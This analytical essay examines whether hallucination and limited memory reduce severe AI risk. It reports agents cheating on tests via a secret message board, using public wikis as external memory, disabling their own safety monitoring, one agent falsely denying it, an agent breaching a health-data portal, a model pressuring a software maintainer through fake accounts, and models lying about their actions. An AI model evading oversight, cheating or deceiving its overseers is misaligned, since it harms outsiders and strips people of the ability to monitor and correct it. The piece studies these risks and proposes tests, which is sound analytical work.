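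The economic effect is harder to explain. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same as in 2025. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, and nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. Checking could be taking up the time that AI saves, or people could be overestimating the savings, as the programmers in METR's study did.

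Light use is a simpler explanation. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI let them do three hours' work in that time, they would save less than 4% of a 40-hour week, too little to show clearly in a firm's profits. Other staff may have used AI more, but an average this low suggests that many firms had barely begun to use it.

Slow reorganisation may also have held deployment back. In a survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 6% of respondents said AI brought significant value and at least 5% of operating profit. Nearly three quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the rest. One of the researchers concludes that organisations are increasingly limited by their ability to absorb change. These findings support Narayanan and Kapoor only weakly, because well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and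 making money.

A trial inside one company could distinguish between these explanations. Some teams would get a more accurate model, some a system that learned from their corrections, some help with redesigning their work, and some a combination. The researchers would time all the work, including the checking, and have outsiders grade the results. If learning from corrections raised output without any redesign, Patel's explanation would gain a lot of support. If none of the changes raised output without redesign, the results would strongly support Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation instead.

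The claim that the limits keep AI out of dangerous roles has the least support. OpenAI gave agents access to passwords and payments in the same autumn that its best model failed more than a third of everyday tasks, and large companies expanded their use of agents while their own risk staff named inaccuracy as a leading concern. Caution did affect the terms of that access, leading to approval screens and the decision to scrap a deceptive model. Whether approval screens remain effective depends on how people use them. The companies could publish how often users reject a proposed purchase, how long they look at the screen before approving one, and how many switch off approval where a product allows it. If users approved nearly everything within a second or two, the approval step would provide very little protection.

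## Do the limits make severe AI risks smaller or larger?

Hallucination and the lack of persistent memory have probably made severe AI risks smaller so far, because a system that makes mistakes and forgets has trouble carrying out a long harmful plan. These risks include AI-assisted weapons, attacks on infrastructure, and AI systems that work against the people who run them. But the protection weakens as models improve, and it did not stop agents from breaking into other organisations' systems in 2026.

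### Error and forgetting as safeguards

Anthropic has argued in detail that unreliability offers this protection in its reports on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own does something that contributes to a later catastrophe, such as falsifying safety research. Anthropic (2025) judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 very low but not negligible. One of its three main reasons was that the model was unreliable on complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. Opus 4 still hallucinated fairly often and sometimes tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up, which would make it hard to fund a secret operation. Anthropic found this unreliability reassuring about harm that takes long and careful execution, but less so about harm from a single act, where errors have no chance to compound.

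In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that Opus 4 was unreliable on long tasks and that the risk was low. But it thought the model might do hour-long software tasks reliably if a developer spent enough on the surrounding software, for example by taking a vote among 1,000 attempts. METR doubted that this made Opus 4 dangerous, since the method is expensive and sabotage would require far more than the ability to do hour-long tasks. Still, voting can make a system much more reliable than the model inside it. If a model picks the right one of two options 60% of the time, and its errors are independent, the majority of 101 attempts is right about 98% of the time.

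Anthropic also counts limited memory as a safeguard. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, makes roughly this argument:

1. A model is very unlikely to have enough access to cause a catastrophe within a single context window.
2. It would therefore have to pass a plan to other sessions, or carry the plan through compaction in its own.
3. To do so it would have to write the plan down, in code or messages that staff and automatic monitors may read.
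4. Most catastrophes would take at least a few days to become irreversible, so somebody would probably notice in time.

In the same report, none of the 16 staff surveyed thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Some said it had trouble keeping track of large codebases. But on one programming test, new software around the model more than doubled its usual performance. Anthropic took this as a sign that some of the limits on the model's abilities came from its tools, not only from the model itself. This somewhat supports the overhang argument, although the test did not involve memory.

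Anthropic still counted limited memory as a safeguard two months later, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview. It also counted people's limited trust in its models. Because Claude makes mistakes, staff review its important work, and that review could also catch deliberate faults. Anthropic expects this safeguard to weaken as models become more reliable. People tend to stop checking when accidental errors become rare, even if the chance of a deliberate fault hasn't changed.

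### How OpenAI's agents got around forgetting

A group of models can share information even if none of them has lasting memory. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI agents taking cybersecurity tests set up a secret message board inside the company's systems and used it throughout May and June to swap ideas for cheating. OpenAI's staff didn't notice for weeks.

The agents also posted on public websites, making over 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents went rogue*. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* also lists comment boards and a university's link shortener. These pages could serve as improvised external memory, since a note on a wiki remains after the agent that wrote it stops.

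Anthropic had argued only that somebody would probably notice if plans spread, and only for deployments with safeguards like its own. In April it had considered agents exchanging messages on the open internet, and judged the risk low partly because few people had access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI's weeks of delay therefore don't refute Anthropic's argument, but they make its third and fourth steps less convincing.

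The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when OpenAI's troubles prompted it to look back. In August, it found a fourth incident, from January, that involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had not known about that incident when it rated Opus 4.6's risk as very low in February.

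In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, because the incidents made the company less certain. Forgetting still makes a long plan harder to carry out, but it works as a safeguard only if somebody reads what the agents write down.

### Bad advice to attackers

Hallucination could also protect people by misleading would-be attackers, but the protection is weaker when attackers can discover errors quickly. Someone who asks for malicious software can run it, and a made-up function fails at once, which delays the attacker by a few minutes. Anthropic also considers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 its most capable models yet at cybersecurity tasks, so hallucination offers little protection against cyberattacks.

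A model's errors probably offer more protection in biology, where experiments are slow and a novice may not recognise a bad answer. But that protection is too uncertain to rely on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons.

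Better calibration could weaken this protection even if a model learned no new facts, because an attacker would know which answers to trust. Refusing dangerous requests protects people better than answering them badly, and refusal doesn't have to weaken as accuracy improves.

### What caused the agent incidents

An unreliable agent with real permissions can do serious harm without a hostile aim. In its February report, Anthropic included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of catastrophe. The April report leaves out "honest mistakes". Mowshowitz criticises the same omission in Anthropic's August report, arguing that most of the harm in OpenAI's incidents was incidental. For example, the agents corrupted part of OpenAI's training process, which could distort safety research as badly as deliberate sabotage. A report on misalignment can reasonably have a narrower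 scope, but its "low" risk rating then doesn't cover honest mistakes, such as an agent wiring money to a hallucinated account.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents..." (October 2026). These incidents are weaker evidence about hallucination than they may seem, because the count doesn't show how many involved a false belief or a lost instruction.

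In the message-board case, the agents reportedly aimed to cheat on tests. On the public websites, the agents posted despite evaluation instructions not to. Compaction might have removed those instructions, as it did in Summer Yue's case, but there is no public evidence that it did. Forgetting also seems unlikely to explain a secret board that agents kept using for two months. OpenAI calls the wiki incident "misalignment".

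A false belief is more plausible in two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October. ABC News' "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring" (October 2026) reports that agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. They may have misunderstood what they were allowed to do. One agent then falsely denied having done it. The denial could have been an honest error if the record of its action had dropped out of its context window. Otherwise, the agent either overlooked the record or lied. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

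The cause of the Medicare breach is also unclear. In June, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The case is good evidence that agents with internet access can harm outsiders, but it isn't evidence that hallucination was the cause, because the breach alone doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood its permissions, lost an instruction or disregarded one.

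In a review of its own cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic tested whether a false belief explained an attack by Mythos 5. The model had said it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it was not. If that belief had caused the attack, making the situation clearer should have stopped it, but Mythos 5 still attacked. Anthropic found no single root cause. The model may have taken the extra evidence as part of the simulation, so the test doesn't completely rule out a false belief.

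The UK AI Security Institute's "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident" (October 2026) reports a similar result. In a July test, Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, but the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, it frequently said that such an attack would be harmful, so it evidently had the relevant knowledge and did not act on it.

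Incident collections can't yet show which cause is most common. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, and METR warns that many of the accounts contain too little information to interpret easily. Of the 24, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, probably because Anthropic publishes so much, so the counts are a poor guide to how often its agents misbehave compared with other developers' agents.

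Lost context is the documented explanation for only one of the cases described here, Yue's, and hallucination is not the established main cause of any of them. Better factual accuracy would therefore probably not have prevented most of them. The cases are also evidence against the idea that models are too unreliable to be dangerous, since one agent was reliable enough to break into another company's network.

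Rare misbehaviour can still matter at scale. Anthropic detected Mythos Preview lying about actions it had taken to get around an obstacle, or making them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of its outputs. At that rate, a billion outputs could include up to 2,000 such cases.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats unreliability and loss of control as separate risks, both of which come from malfunctions. It says agents heighten the reliability risk because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm. It concludes that current techniques reduce failures, but not to the level that many high-stakes uses require. The report appeared in February, before most of these incidents, and judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, though they were improving at relevant ones such as working independently. The incidents show that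 agents can get out of a company's control for weeks, but they don't overturn that judgement, since OpenAI did eventually shut its agents down.

### Risks from memory that lasts

If a model keeps learning after release, it may come to behave differently from the version its developer tested. Anthropic checks training tasks for flaws that would reward cheating before it trains a model on them. It fixed many such flaws before training Mythos Preview, but missed some. A model that learns during use learns from the tasks its users give it, which no developer can check in advance. If users praise an agent for finishing quickly, for example, it may learn to skip safety checks.

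Anthropic's experiments suggest that a model that learns to cheat on training tasks may start to misbehave elsewhere. To study this, its researchers trained four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 using realistic variations on the company's usual methods. An automated audit rated all four as less well aligned than comparable models, and a brief human review found seriously deceptive behaviour in each. However, the researchers had set out to produce misaligned models, and Anthropic has not found that small changes to its normal training readily cause subtle or consistent misalignment. The experiments demonstrate that drift is possible, but its likelihood in ordinary use is unknown.

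Frequent updates would also require frequent audits, and audits miss some problems. In another experiment, an automatic audit identified the problem in seven of ten models that researchers had instructed to behave oddly. Suppose a nightly update has one chance in 1,000 of introducing a serious fault, and audits catch 70% of faults. Over a year, the chance that at least one fault goes undetected is about 10%. With only four updates a year and the same odds for each, the chance is about 0.1%. A nightly update would probably change the model less than a new release does, but the developer would also have less time to test it.

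Stored notes can cause trouble even when the weights never change. Ding and colleagues explain that developers often assess an agent's safety one task at a time, on the assumption that a clean prompt and authorised tools are enough. An agent with persistent memory may act on something from months earlier:

- A saved password may keep working after the user meant to withdraw access.
- An old summary may outweigh new evidence because the search ranks it higher.
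- False information that an attacker plants in one conversation may affect a later one, after the attacker has gone.

Checking the current prompt doesn't fix any of these problems, because the fault is already in the notes. Accidental errors, like those Spencer found in stored memories, can last the same way, but we can't infer from them how often a planted memory would survive.

Privacy is another concern. Ding and colleagues warn that private memories can leak from one user to another if the software doesn't restrict who may use them. Deletion can be incomplete, because a detail may survive in a summary after the original note is deleted. If a model learns by updating its weights, deletion could be harder still. In the experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, facts that the model seemed to forget had left traces in its weights. Nobody tried to extract them, but the result suggests that a model's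 failure to repeat someone's address is poor evidence that the address is gone.

Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on memory and found that they focus more on storing and retrieving information than on controlling, correcting or removing it. The ability to undo a bad memory and its effects was especially rare.

Persistent memory can also improve safety. An agent that remembers being told never to delete files without approval is safer than one that must be told again each session. Notes are easier to inspect than weights, and Anthropic's memory argument depends on this, since its monitors look for plans in text. If a model could carry a plan between sessions in its weights, the monitors might have no text to read. The safety case is therefore stronger for notes than for learning in the weights.

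### Present harm and severe risk

Some critics argue that attention to severe risk distracts from present harm. Legislators, journalists and safety researchers have limited time, so working on hypothetical catastrophes leaves them less for defamation, fraud and bad medical advice. Warnings about superintelligence may also make a company's products seem more capable than they are. The distraction argument needs evidence that attention to one concern reduces attention to the other, and Marcus is a counterexample because he campaigns about both.

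The usual reply is that the same measures reduce both kinds of harm. This is true of some measures and not of others:

| Measure | Effect on present harm | Effect on severe risk |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing agent incidents | Warns users and affected websites | Shows whether agents coordinate or evade limits |
| Approval before irreversible actions | Protects a user's email or savings | Limits what a rogue agent can do |
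| Retesting models that keep learning | Catches new factual errors | Catches changes in behaviour |
| Liability for damage | Compensates victims and encourages care | Encourages care only up to what a company can pay |
| Testing for help with biological weapons | Little | Direct |
| Removing fake pornography | Direct | Little |

In the DseWiki incident, thousands of unwanted edits were an immediate nuisance to the people who ran the forum and also a warning that agents could coordinate in public without their developer noticing. OpenAI did not disclose the incident at first because it seemed similar to others the company had shared. Outside researchers kept finding more affected sites (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI has since said that standards for sharing such incidents are overdue. A rule requiring prompt disclosure would have helped both the forum's owners and safety researchers.

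Liability can give a company good reason to prevent defamation, but much less reason to prevent a catastrophe, because the company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company with $100 billion in assets runs a one in 1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $100 million. Reducing severe risks therefore has to depend more on testing before release.

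The complaint about distraction is partly right about what companies choose to assess. Anthropic's August report covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its misalignment assessment leaves out honest mistakes, although a hallucinating agent with access to a hospital's records could do serious damage. Including such mistakes would make the report more useful to both sides of the dispute.

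### Observations that would move each side

Developers could test whether forgetting makes agents safer by giving the same agents the same tasks in a sealed environment, with and without persistent memory. If agents with memory broke rules no more often and their violations lasted no longer, the case for treating forgetting as a safeguard would be weaker. If their violations were much more frequent or harder to stop, companies would have a strong reason to delay giving memory to agents with sensitive access.

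To find out why an agent broke a rule, investigators need to know exactly what was in its context window at the time. They could then replay that moment many times, first unchanged, then with any missing instruction restored, and then with any false belief corrected. If the agent broke the rule in 40 of 100 unchanged runs but only two of 100 with the instruction restored, lost context would be the main cause. If neither change made much difference, as in the replays with Mythos 5, better memory and accuracy would not be enough to make the agent safe.

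Continual learning would be less worrying if a model learned from real work for a year and kept passing the same safety tests, as well as tests it had not seen. If models repeatedly drifted in ways that audits missed, that would justify keeping the weights of widely used models fixed.

To test whether concern about severe AI risk distracts from present harms, researchers could compare the staff, money and new rules that legislatures and companies devoted to present harms before and after they took up severe risk. A clear fall relative to similar institutions would support the critics who say it does. If spending on both rose together, that would suggest that concern about severe risk draws attention to AI in general.
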